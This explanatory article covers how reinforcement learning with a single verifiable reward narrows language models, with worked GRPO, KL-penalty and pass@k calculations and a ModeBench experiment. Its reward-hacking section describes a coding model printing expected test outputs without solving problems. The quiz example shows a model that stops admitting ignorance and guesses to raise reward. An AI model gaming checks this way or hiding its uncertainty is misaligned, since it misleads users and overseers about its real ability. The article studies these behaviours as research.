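# Behavioural collapse in language models trained on a single verifiable reward

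## What is a single verifiable reward, and what counts as collapse?

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws the next one. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then adjust it for particular uses. One way to adjust it is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, something scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more probable and the others less probable.

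In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores the model's responses. For example, a short program can compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer. The reward is "single" because one number from one check scores the whole response, regardless of how clear the explanation is or which method the model chose. Models trained this way usually get better at passing the check, but they may also get narrower. Behavioural collapse covers three kinds of narrowing: mode collapse, loss of unscored behaviour, and training collapse.

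### Policies, rollouts and verifiers

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For a given prompt, such as a mathematics problem, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning. A rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training, and the verifier is the program or rule that determines whether the rollout earns the reward. In the simplest case, the verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

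The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open methods for refining language models. It took an existing form of reinforcement learning, in which a second neural network had learned to predict human preferences, and replaced that network with a checking function. For school mathematics, the function extracts the final number and compares it with the reference answer. For instructions such as a word limit, it tests whether the response obeys. These checks are easy to run but literal, so a program's acceptance of an answer doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. When the same team evaluated models on competition mathematics, a more lenient way of finding the answer in the text sometimes raised reported scores by up to 10 points, with no change in the models.

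The method spread after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no human-written solutions to imitate, and scored the final answers by rule. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method needed no human graders and avoided learned reward models, which the researchers had found easy to exploit in large training runs. Even this standard example used more than one reward, since a second reward of equal weight checked that the model put its reasoning between the right tags.

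Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, dates "the RL era" from that release. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pre-training for DeepSeek-R1, and more than 1.7 times as many for Beam, a model from October 2026.

### One GRPO update

Most experiments on collapse use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the scores still came from a learned reward model. The previous standard algorithm trained an extra network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the score a response should get. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout's score with those of other rollouts for the same prompt.

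Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for one problem and three are correct. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about −0.77. The algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make every token in a correct rollout more probable in its context and every token in a wrong rollout less probable, in proportion to the rollout's advantage. A clipping rule limits the size of these changes. At the common setting of 0.2, a token that starts with probability 0.10 gets no further push upward from that batch once it reaches 0.12.

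The size of the advantage depends on how rare success was in the group:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

The result of this calculation doesn't depend on the units of the reward. If the verifier gives +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the three correct rollouts still each get +1.29.

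Suppose two of the three correct rollouts use algebra and the third finds the answer by trial and error. All three get the same advantage, +1.29, and the reward gives the policy no incentive to favour one method or to keep both. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, call this the objective's indifference, since a policy that always gives one correct answer achieves the same maximum as one that spreads its probability evenly over all of them. But algebra appears twice in the batch, so the update reinforces it twice and trial and error only once, and this imbalance starts the concentration.

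In the top and bottom rows of the table, where the eight rollouts are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by a zero standard deviation.) The verifier's signal then contributes nothing to the update. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch contains only groups with both correct and wrong rollouts.

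### Entropy, the KL penalty and pass@k

Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy at that step is 1.39 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If one of the four has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. Training software usually logs the average over all tokens in the sampled responses, which is how Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define policy entropy in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, the average began at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon came close to zero. Many researchers call this drop "entropy collapse". It describes a change in token probabilities and does not by itself show that the model has lost any behaviour.

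The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, often the model at the start of training. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this drift by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference's probabilities for each response, then averaging across responses the policy generates. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and 0.37 if the reference splits evenly between two responses while the policy splits 90 to 10. The training objective subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a coefficient, from the reward. *Tulu 3* found that a smaller coefficient let the model drift further, and that more drift typically meant lower average scores across a broad set of tests.

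The strength of the penalty varies widely. DeepSeek used a coefficient of 0.04 for its 2024 mathematics model and 0.001 for *DeepSeek-R1*, where it also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without limiting how far the policy could eventually move. *DAPO* removed the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference but doesn't reward diversity, so if the reference already favours one answer, the penalty keeps the policy near that preference.

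Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave three example problems that their model solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per sample. Ten samples would solve the second problem about 85% of the time. For the third, ten samples would give a 5% chance of success, and a hundred would give 39%.

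In practice p is unknown, so researchers generate more than k samples and calculate the fraction of possible groups of k that include at least one success. The eight rollouts above form 28 possible pairs, ten of which contain only wrong answers, so the pass@2 estimate is 18/28, or 0.64. Substituting 3/8 for p in the simple formula would give 0.61, but Chen and colleagues showed that this method is biased.

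Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. For example, suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 0.16 to 0.475, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 1 to 0.5. Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), and interpreted large-k results as a measure of what a model can solve at all.

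One worry about that interpretation is that a model with hundreds of attempts may reach a right answer by luck, through faulty reasoning. The researchers checked by hand the hardest school problems that each model had solved. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guesswork therefore explains little of the success on these problems, though the samples are small.

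### Three kinds of collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on a few of the acceptable responses, even if its accuracy holds or rises. For example, a verifier for the prompt "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" accepts 11, 13, 17 and 19. Before training, a hypothetical model gives each of these answers 15% of the time and a wrong number the other 40%. After training, it always answers 13. Its accuracy has risen from 60% to 100%, but it no longer gives 11, 17 or 19.

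Pass@k would miss this loss of variety. In the example, pass@8 rises from 0.999 to 1. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that pass@k and a simple count of distinct correct answers both rise with accuracy. They propose instead measuring the probability that two correct responses belong to different modes, which falls from 0.75 to 0 for the prime-number policy. On their easier tasks, leading commercial models got 99.1% of questions right and averaged 0.232 on this measure. The most varied model with under two billion parameters solved only 27.3% of its prompts but scored 0.570. This comparison shows that a more accurate model can give less varied answers, but because it is between different models, it cannot show what reinforcement learning did to any of them.

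What counts as a mode depends on the task. In d'Aliberti and colleagues' benchmark, two colourings of the same graph are different modes because they are different answers, while in the algebra problems the modes are different ways to reach the same answer. Rewording a solution does not make a new mode. Losing modes removes most of what the model could offer someone who wants alternatives to choose from, but it doesn't matter to someone who needs only one prime number.

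Loss of unscored behaviour is the decline of a quality that the reward does not measure. Suppose a model is given 1,000 quiz questions. Before training, it answers 500 correctly and 200 incorrectly, and responds "I don't know" to the other 300. The verifier gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can never lower the reward and may raise it. After training, the model answers every question, getting 540 right and 460 wrong. The logged reward rises by four percentage points, but the number of wrong answers more than doubles.

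DeepSeek ran into a related problem when it trained a model with only rule-based rewards. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The company later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

Training collapse is an abrupt fall in task performance during training, often with degenerate output. For example, a hypothetical coding model passes 70% of its tests at step 2,000. By step 2,200 it passes 1% and fills most responses with closing brackets until it reaches the length limit. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports a similar collapse in a study that trained small models under six related objectives. In one run, accuracy on a standard set of maths problems fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and stayed near zero. Responses ran to the maximum length, and the share containing a properly marked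 final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. By then, nearly every group of responses was entirely wrong, which leaves almost nothing to learn from, as the GRPO table shows.

Each kind of collapse can occur without the others. The prime-number model works perfectly and may still admit ignorance wherever it should, in which case it has suffered only mode collapse. The quiz model has become unreliable about its own knowledge, but its accuracy never crashed, and it may offer as many different answers as before to questions with several right ones. Training collapse is harder to isolate, because a model that prints only brackets has also lost its variety and candour. But if a model suddenly stops marking its final answers in the way the verifier expects, its measured performance drops to zero even though its solutions remain as varied and candid as they were.

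### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. A coding model hacks its reward if it detects the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without solving the problem. A model can also collapse when the verifier makes no mistake, as the prime-number model does even though its answers are always correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, overlooks this case when it describes solutions that pass without being correct as the only failure mode of a deterministic verifier. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of reward design, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat reward hacking and diversity collapse as separate problems.

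Reward hacking and collapse can overlap. If the coding model uses the same trick on every task, it has hacked the reward and also concentrated on one kind of accepted response. Yu and colleagues separate the two by counting modes only among responses that pass the verifier and have valid reasoning, so a trick does not count as a mode worth preserving. The quiz model is a borderline case. Its lucky guesses earn reward meant for knowledge, which looks like hacking, but each rewarded answer is true. Here hacking and collapse describe how the model earned its reward and what it stopped doing, which are two aspects of the same change.

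### Why low entropy does not prove mode collapse

Mode collapse is a loss of spread, but it cannot be read directly from entropy, which measures spread over wrong answers as well as right ones. Yu and colleagues split the entropy of the full distribution over responses into terms for uncertainty about success or failure, variety among successful responses, and variety among failed ones. The last two terms are weighted by how often each outcome occurs.

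In the prime-number example, suppose the 40% of answers that are wrong are spread evenly over eight numbers, which gives a starting entropy over answers of 2.34 nats. Training could produce a policy that makes no errors and gives each of the four primes 25% of the time, with an entropy of 1.39 nats. It could also produce a policy that makes the same errors at the same rate but always says 13 when it is right, with an entropy of 1.50 nats. The first policy has the lower entropy, even though it has not collapsed at all and the second has collapsed completely among its correct answers.

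The logged entropy is also an average per token, so a value that looks like certainty can still allow many different responses. An average of 0.01 nats adds up to 10 nats over a thousand-token response, which is the entropy of a choice among about 22,000 equally likely responses. Those might be 22,000 wordings of one proof or many wordings of a handful of different proofs, and the average would be the same in both cases.

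Experiments support this, at least for small models. One of the six objectives that Yu and colleagues tested drove token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The resulting models, at two sizes, still solved 61% and 71% of the mathematics problems, up from 48.6% and 36%, and kept about 84% and 86% of the base model's effective number of valid solution strategies. These were the largest losses of strategies among the methods compared, so entropy was still relevant, but a reader who saw only the entropy curve would have expected a far larger loss. Yu and colleagues ran each configuration once, on one family of models, and used another model to judge whether the reasoning was valid.

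High entropy does not guarantee stable accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement-learning runs, describes models whose accuracy repeatedly rose and fell even though their entropy did not collapse. Establishing mode collapse requires sorting the correct responses into distinct solutions and comparing their shares before and after training.

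## Why does a reward that treats all correct answers alike end up favouring one?

Suppose a model can solve a problem by two correct methods. It uses method A in 30% of its attempts and method B in 10%, and gets the other 60% wrong. The verifier gives 1 for a correct answer by either method and 0 for a wrong answer, yet GRPO training tends to make A increasingly dominant among the model's successes. The standard explanation is that the reward does not distinguish between the methods, but sampling widens A's lead until B is too rare to appear in the training batches. Whether collapse is inevitable, as some researchers conclude, depends on the update rule, the KL penalty and the definition of collapse.

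### The reward leaves the choice open

With a binary verifier, a policy's expected reward is the total probability it puts on correct answers, which in the example is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. Every policy that puts all its probability on correct answers reaches the maximum of 1, however it divides that probability between A and B. Lochab and colleagues state this indifference as Theorem 4.1.

Earlier in training, moving five percentage points of probability from A to B also leaves the expected reward unchanged, at 0.40. The reward therefore neither discourages nor encourages dropping B, so the cause must lie in how training changes the policy.

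### How a lead grows

The simplest case to analyse is a policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each possible outcome. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: outcome i, with logit z_i, gets probability p_i = exp(z_i) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Because every outcome has the same denominator, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is just the difference between their logits:

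log(p_i / p_j) = z_i − z_j

To see how the ratio changes, it is enough to know how fast each logit moves. Gradient ascent moves a logit in proportion to its effect on the expected reward. Raising z_i slightly increases p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other probability p_k at the rate p_i p_k. Multiplying these changes by the rewards and adding them up gives p_i(r_i − r̄), where r_i is the reward of outcome i and r̄ is the policy's average reward. The difference r_i − r̄ is the advantage a_i, here without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Subtracting the rate for j from the rate for i gives

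d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

This is Theorem 3.1 of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026). In the example, both methods earn the same reward and have the same advantage, 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. But A's logit rises three times as fast because A is three times as common. Its rate is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, compared with 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06 for B, so the log-ratio of A to B grows at 0.12 per unit of training time.

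In a sampled batch, the factor p_i is how often answer i appears. Eight rollouts contain 2.4 As and 0.8 Bs on average, and each correct rollout gets the same push. For GRPO, Lochab and colleagues derive an expected change in the log-ratio that is proportional to the number of rollouts, the shared advantage and the gap p_A − p_B. The factor would remain even with unlimited samples, because raising A's logit by 0.1 adds about 0.018 to the model's accuracy, while raising B's by the same amount adds about 0.006. Gradient ascent changes each logit in proportion to its effect on accuracy, so it raises A's more.

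Lochab and colleagues tested this mechanism on a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and no KL penalty. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the initial favourite came to dominate in all five runs. The same happened when the ratio was only 1.5:1.2:1. The entropy among correct outputs ended at about 16% of its maximum in the first case and 32% in the second. When all three started equal, one still came to dominate in every run, but it was the same output in only three of the five, and each of the other two dominated once. With equal starting probabilities, the expected drift is zero, so one output gets ahead by chance and the feedback then widens its lead.

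### When an answer stops appearing

A group of eight rollouts contains no B with probability 0.9^8, or 0.43, and no A with probability 0.7^8, or 0.06. If B's probability falls to 0.01, the chance that a group contains no B rises to 0.99^8, or 0.92. As a rough threshold, an answer seldom gets any direct reinforcement if its probability is much lower than 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts per prompt. Larger groups lower this threshold but do not remove it. With 64 rollouts per group, an answer with probability 0.01 is still absent from about 53% of groups.

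When B is absent from a group, its probability can rise or fall. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so the update doesn't change the logit of an absent outcome, but its probability can still change because the other logits do. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probabilities of all unsampled outcomes change by the same factor. They fall whenever every correct answer in the group is more likely than every wrong one.

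Suppose a group contains three As and five different wrong answers, each with probability 0.06, but no Bs. Reinforcing A takes up more probability than suppressing the wrong answers frees, so B becomes less likely. If all five wrong rollouts had given the same answer, with probability 0.60, suppressing it would free more probability than A takes up, and B would become more likely. Lochab and colleagues say that unsampled answers generally lose probability, but Fan and colleagues' condition suggests that this is mainly a risk once the model already does well on the problem.

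Lochab and colleagues also call the pruning irreversible, which is slightly too strong. At a probability of 0.01, B still appears in about one group in 13. Recovery is so slow because B often appears in groups where every answer is correct, and those groups give no signal. B gains only when the group also contains a wrong answer.

A larger gap between the toy model and a real run is how much training each prompt gets. The toy policy gets hundreds of updates on one prompt. In Lochab and colleagues' language-model experiments, the run passed through 10,000 training problems twice, with eight rollouts per problem each time. That is 16 rollouts per problem, too few for the feedback to have much effect on any one problem. The argument therefore applies only if the preference for A carries over from one problem to the next.

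Fan and colleagues argue that collapse can spread between problems because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that favours a method on one problem also favours it on related problems. Their derivation assumes that the gradients for related problems point in broadly similar directions. In a small experiment with classes named after cat breeds, training only on "Persian" reduced accuracy on the held-out class "Siamese", and accuracy fell faster when the coupling between the classes was stronger. This supports the idea that collapse can spread, but a toy classifier cannot show how far a tendency to use algebra spreads across thousands of mathematics problems.

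### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues argue that any outcome that gets slightly ahead grows exponentially relative to the others until it has all the probability, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Their theorem gives the direction of the drift in the example. But the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities grows exponentially only if the drift in its logarithm stays constant, and with a binary reward that drift shrinks as accuracy rises. The advantage of a correct answer is one minus the model's accuracy, so it falls from 0.60 at the start to 0.10 at 90% accuracy and 0.01 at 99%.

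Solving the drift equations for the example, with all wrong answers treated as a single outcome, gives the following path:

| Accuracy | Method A | Method B | Ratio of A to B | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 24 | 59 |
| 99.9% | 0.986 | 0.013 | 74 | 520 |

At 90% accuracy the model still uses B in a tenth of its attempts, as it did at the start, although B's share of the correct answers has fallen from 25% to 11%. After that the model also uses B less often, but the decline is slow. Late in training, the ratio of A to B grows roughly as the square root of training time. In this idealised model, Sinha and colleagues are therefore right that A eventually displaces B, but wrong about how quickly. A run that stops at 90% accuracy is still far from complete collapse.

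GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves along this path but not, on average, the path itself. Sampling also slows the policy, because at 99% accuracy about 92% of groups of eight are entirely correct and contribute nothing to the update. Fan and colleagues similarly conclude from their own analysis that normalised updates shrink as accuracy approaches one, which slows the collapse without removing its cause.

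The choice of optimisation algorithm appears to matter. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. The natural gradient, an alternative from reinforcement-learning theory, measures it by how much the policy's probabilities change. For a softmax policy, the natural gradient update multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(ηQ), where η is the step size and Q is the outcome's expected return, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes out this update, and *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies it with the classical "multiplicative weights" algorithm. A and B have the same return, so the update multiplies both probabilities by the same number and their ratio stays at 3.

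Under this rule, the log-ratio changes in proportion to the difference between the two rewards, so it stays constant when the rewards are equal. Yet Sinha and colleagues' abstract uses this rule to describe the dynamics behind inevitable collapse. Their theorem, which applies to ordinary gradient ascent on the logits, does support the feedback argument.

Even the natural gradient preserves the ratio only on average. To estimate the update from samples, the algorithm divides each reward by the probability of the outcome it drew. B is three times as rare as A, so each appearance of B counts three times as much, which exactly offsets its rarity on average. But in any finite run, B may appear more or less often than its probability predicts, and these deviations accumulate. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that the sampled version has a nonzero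 chance of ending up with all its probability on any given action, even an inferior one.

*Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes natural-gradient training with noisy rewards as a combination of selection and random diffusion. Selection follows the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which variants of equal fitness keep their relative shares. Diffusion can still cause one correct answer to replace another, much as a neutral gene variant can take over a small population, but the more common answer has no systematic tendency to become even more common.

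Neither calculation exactly describes language-model training, which normally uses ordinary gradients with adaptive step sizes on billions of shared parameters. But the comparison shows that the systematic drift towards the more common answer comes from combining a binary reward with a particular way of updating the parameters, not from the reward alone.

### What the KL penalty would preserve

The calculations so far leave out the KL penalty. Adding it changes the objective, and the new objective is no longer indifferent. If nothing limits which distributions the model can represent, there is a single best policy:

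best probability of y = base probability of y × exp(R(y)/β) / ζ

Here R(y) is the reward, β is the coefficient of the penalty, and ζ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. (The reference model in the penalty is taken to be the base model.) A correct answer's probability gets multiplied by exp(1/β) and a wrong answer's by 1, before the rescaling. Since A and B get the same multiplier, their ratio does not change. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that this is true for every value of β. In the example:

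| Policy | Method A | Method B | Wrong answers | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 3 |
| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 3 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | below 0.001 | 3 |

Weakening the penalty makes B more common in this table, whereas B fell to 0.013 in the drift calculation above. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. Dymetman (2026) calls this the filtered model in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Of all the policies that never make a mistake, it is the closest to the base model in KL divergence.

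Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) read the formula differently. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, they prove that the optimum raises each correct answer's probability in proportion to its base probability, and they count this "reinforcement bias" as one of two causes of collapse. At β = 0.1, A gains 0.45 and B gains 0.15, so the gap between them widens. But because the gains are proportional, A remains three times as likely as B, and B still has a quarter of the probability among correct answers, so that distribution has not narrowed.

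Their other cause, selection bias, does explain a narrowing. In their set-up, the trainer samples answers from the base model and treats any answer that does not appear as having zero reward. If eight samples contain A but not B, the optimum for β = 0.1 gives B a probability of about 0.000015 instead of 0.25. Likelier answers are more likely to be sampled and so avoid this loss. Fan and colleagues also attribute the problem to sampling, because the KL-regularised optimum never lowers the probability of a correct answer when samples are unlimited, but training on finite batches can.

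A small experiment supports the distinction between the optimal policy and the training process used to reach it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, trained a policy over 100 possible actions, with two separate blocks of 25 earning the reward. With GRPO, the policy kept using both blocks at every positive strength of the KL penalty they tried. They attribute the narrowing in ordinary reinforcement learning to optimisation, since the ideal policy preserves the ratios between the probabilities of correct answers.

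Sinha and colleagues are more sceptical of the penalty, which they say merely opposes a pressure that comes from the objective. In their clearest example, a grid has 35 paths to one outcome and 7 to another, with equal rewards. A policy trained with GRPO reached both outcomes early on but ended up reaching the first nearly 100% of the time. A policy that picked evenly among the 42 paths would reach the second outcome one time in six, so the number of paths alone does not explain the result. However, this run used an entropy bonus, which rewards spread in general, rather than a KL penalty tied to a base model, so it shows only that an entropy bonus failed at one setting.

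A true KL penalty would preserve B at the ideal optimum, but in practice it merely opposes the loss of B, because the incentive to keep B is so small. A policy that always uses A has a KL divergence of 1.20 from the base model, compared with 0.92 for the filtered model, which has a 75 to 25 split. At DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001, this difference amounts to about 0.0003 of reward. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy adds more than 30 times as much. DeepSeek also periodically reset the reference model to the latest policy, which weakens the protection further because the penalty then preserves any narrowing that has already occurred.

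### "Designed to mode collapse"

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum keeps the base model's ratios between correct answers, which seems to conflict with the phrase "Designed to Mode Collapse" in their paper's title. Much of the conflict comes from their definition of collapse. They call a policy multimodal if all high-reward responses have high probability. Suppose the base model uses one correct method a thousand times as often as another. The KL-regularised optimum will do the same, so it fails their definition because the second method remains rare, even though that method is no less likely than it was in the base model.

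Both ways of judging are reasonable. GX-Chen and colleagues' standard matters if the goal is a wide range of solutions from the trained model, but finding out whether training made the model narrower requires a comparison with the base model. By that test, equal rewards do not make the ideal optimum collapse. The 2025 version of the paper includes the necessary qualification, since it refers to correct answers with the same reward but "vastly different" support in the reference model. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* omits this qualification and lists equal verifiable rewards, without further conditions, among the common settings that tend to concentrate the optimum on a single region.

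The paper's other argument concerns unequal rewards, which can make the optimum narrower than the base model. Dividing rewards by a small β magnifies the differences between them. If two responses are equally likely in the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the optimum makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely. A pure right-or-wrong verifier never creates such a gap between correct answers, but adding a small bonus for brevity or tidy formatting would. The effect can also favour rare answers: at the same β, an extra reward of only 0.0011 for method B would make it as likely as A. GX-Chen and colleagues base their proposed correction on this sensitivity.

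Switching from the usual "reverse" KL penalty to the "forward" form doesn't change the result for equal rewards. The forward form averages over responses from the reference model instead of the policy, and GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have estimated it by accident. The forward form has a different formula for its optimum, but equally rewarded answers within the reference model's range still keep the ratio of probabilities they had under that model.

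### A model that cannot reach the ideal

All of this assumes that the model can represent the ideal policy. Dymetman examines what happens when it cannot, using an example small enough to calculate exactly. The vocabulary is 0, 1 and 2, and every response is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible responses. The verifier accepts the nine whose first and last tokens match. The base model produces one of these nine about 35% of the time.

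The policy is a bigram model, so each token it generates depends only on the previous one. The last token must match the first, but the policy has no access to the first token when it generates the last. It therefore cannot reproduce the filtered model, which spreads its probability over all nine valid sequences.

Dymetman trained this policy by exact gradient ascent at a range of penalty strengths, so there was no sampling error. At β = 0.2, three sequences (000, 111 and 222) had 97% of the probability. At β = 0.1, the sequence 000 alone had 97%, and at β = 0.01 it had 99.6%. Across the range, the entropy fell from about 3.1 nats to 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. Other randomly generated base models gave similar results.

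When the penalty is weak, accuracy dominates the objective. A bigram model can easily become accurate by memorising one valid sequence, but it cannot be highly accurate while spreading its probability over all nine, because that would require a dependence between the first and last tokens that it cannot express. As Dymetman stresses, the bigram family contains policies much closer to the filtered model than the ones training found, but the closest one by forward KL divergence is right only about 39% of the time, barely better than the base model.

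The limits of the bigram family explain only part of the collapse. A bigram model chooses the last token from the middle token alone, so to be always right it must pair each middle token with only one first token. That allows at most three valid sequences. A model that copies the previous token reaches this limit, producing 000, 111 and 222 with perfect accuracy. It can also keep those three in their base-model proportions, which gives a lower KL penalty than producing 000 alone. The restriction therefore accounts for the fall from nine sequences to three. The further fall to one, when the penalty is very weak, must come from the path that gradient ascent took.

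Dymetman reports that even when the policy could represent the filtered model exactly, gradient ascent from the base model collapsed at small β. The steep early reward for accuracy drove the policy towards a single sequence before the KL penalty had much influence. The drift formula suggests why the policy then gets stuck. Under the KL penalty, the force restoring a neglected answer is also multiplied by that answer's probability, so it is weakest when the answer is rarest. Starting from a policy already trained with a moderate penalty substantially reduced the collapse.

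It is unclear how much of the bigram result carries over to large language models. They can condition on the first token, so they do not share this limitation, but Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple verifiers, no standard token-by-token model can match the filtered model. Dymetman presents the link between weak penalties and collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

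## How far do reasoning models narrow, and do they lose ability?

The drift calculations predict that a model will narrow, but not how far a real language model will. Measuring that requires problems with several correct solutions, a verifier that can tell those solutions apart, and results for the same model before and after training. Researchers disagree about whether a narrower model has only stopped producing some solutions or has become unable to solve some problems.

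### Counting solutions with ModeBench

d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark of five tasks. For each response, its verifier, an ordinary program, reports whether the answer is correct and, if so, which solution it uses.

| Task | What the model must produce | What makes two correct responses different | Known solutions per problem (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Colours for the blank points of a network, so that no two linked points match | A different colouring | 6.3 |
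| Countdown | An expression that uses each given number once and equals a target | A different calculation, ignoring the order of terms in sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python | A one-line function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | A different list of returned factors | 229 |
| MathIR | A sequence of operations from a menu that isolates x in an equation | A different series of intermediate equations | 5 |
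| PantryPlan | A choice of ingredients that meets nutritional limits | A different set of ingredients | 18.2 |

These averages describe the easiest of five difficulty levels. Each level has 384 training problems and 128 separate test problems per task.

The benchmark measures variety with pairwise correct-mode diversity (PCMD), the probability that two correct responses use different solutions. This is the probability that fell from 0.75 to 0 for the prime-number policy. Suppose a model answers a graph problem eight times and gets six right. Four of the six share one colouring, and the other two each use a different one. Of the 15 pairs of correct responses, 6 repeat a colouring, so PCMD is 1 − 6/15 = 0.6. After training, the model gets all eight right, seven with the first colouring and one with another. Now 21 of the 28 pairs repeat a colouring, so PCMD falls to 0.25, although pass@8 is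 1 both before and after training.

Dividing 1 by (1 − PCMD) gives the effective number of solutions, which is how many equally common solutions would produce the same PCMD. In the example, this number falls from 2.5 to 1.33.

PCMD averages over only the problems a model solves at least twice, so it covers more problems as the model improves. A fall in PCMD could therefore partly reflect the added problems rather than a loss of variety on the old ones.

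### The same models before and after training

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, using GRPO and two variants. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and MaxRL gives correct rollouts more weight when they are rare. Each run went through the training problems eight times with 16 rollouts per problem, or 128 rollouts per problem in all. Three algorithms and five tasks make 15 comparisons, and PCMD on the test problems fell in 14 of them. On the Python task, the untrained model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

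The model had never seen the test problems, so its habits carried over from the problems it practised on. The feedback argument depends on this carry-over, but the evidence for it is limited because each task's training and test problems come from the same generator and have the same form. Carry-over from one graph to another doesn't show that a habit would also carry over from algebra to geometry.

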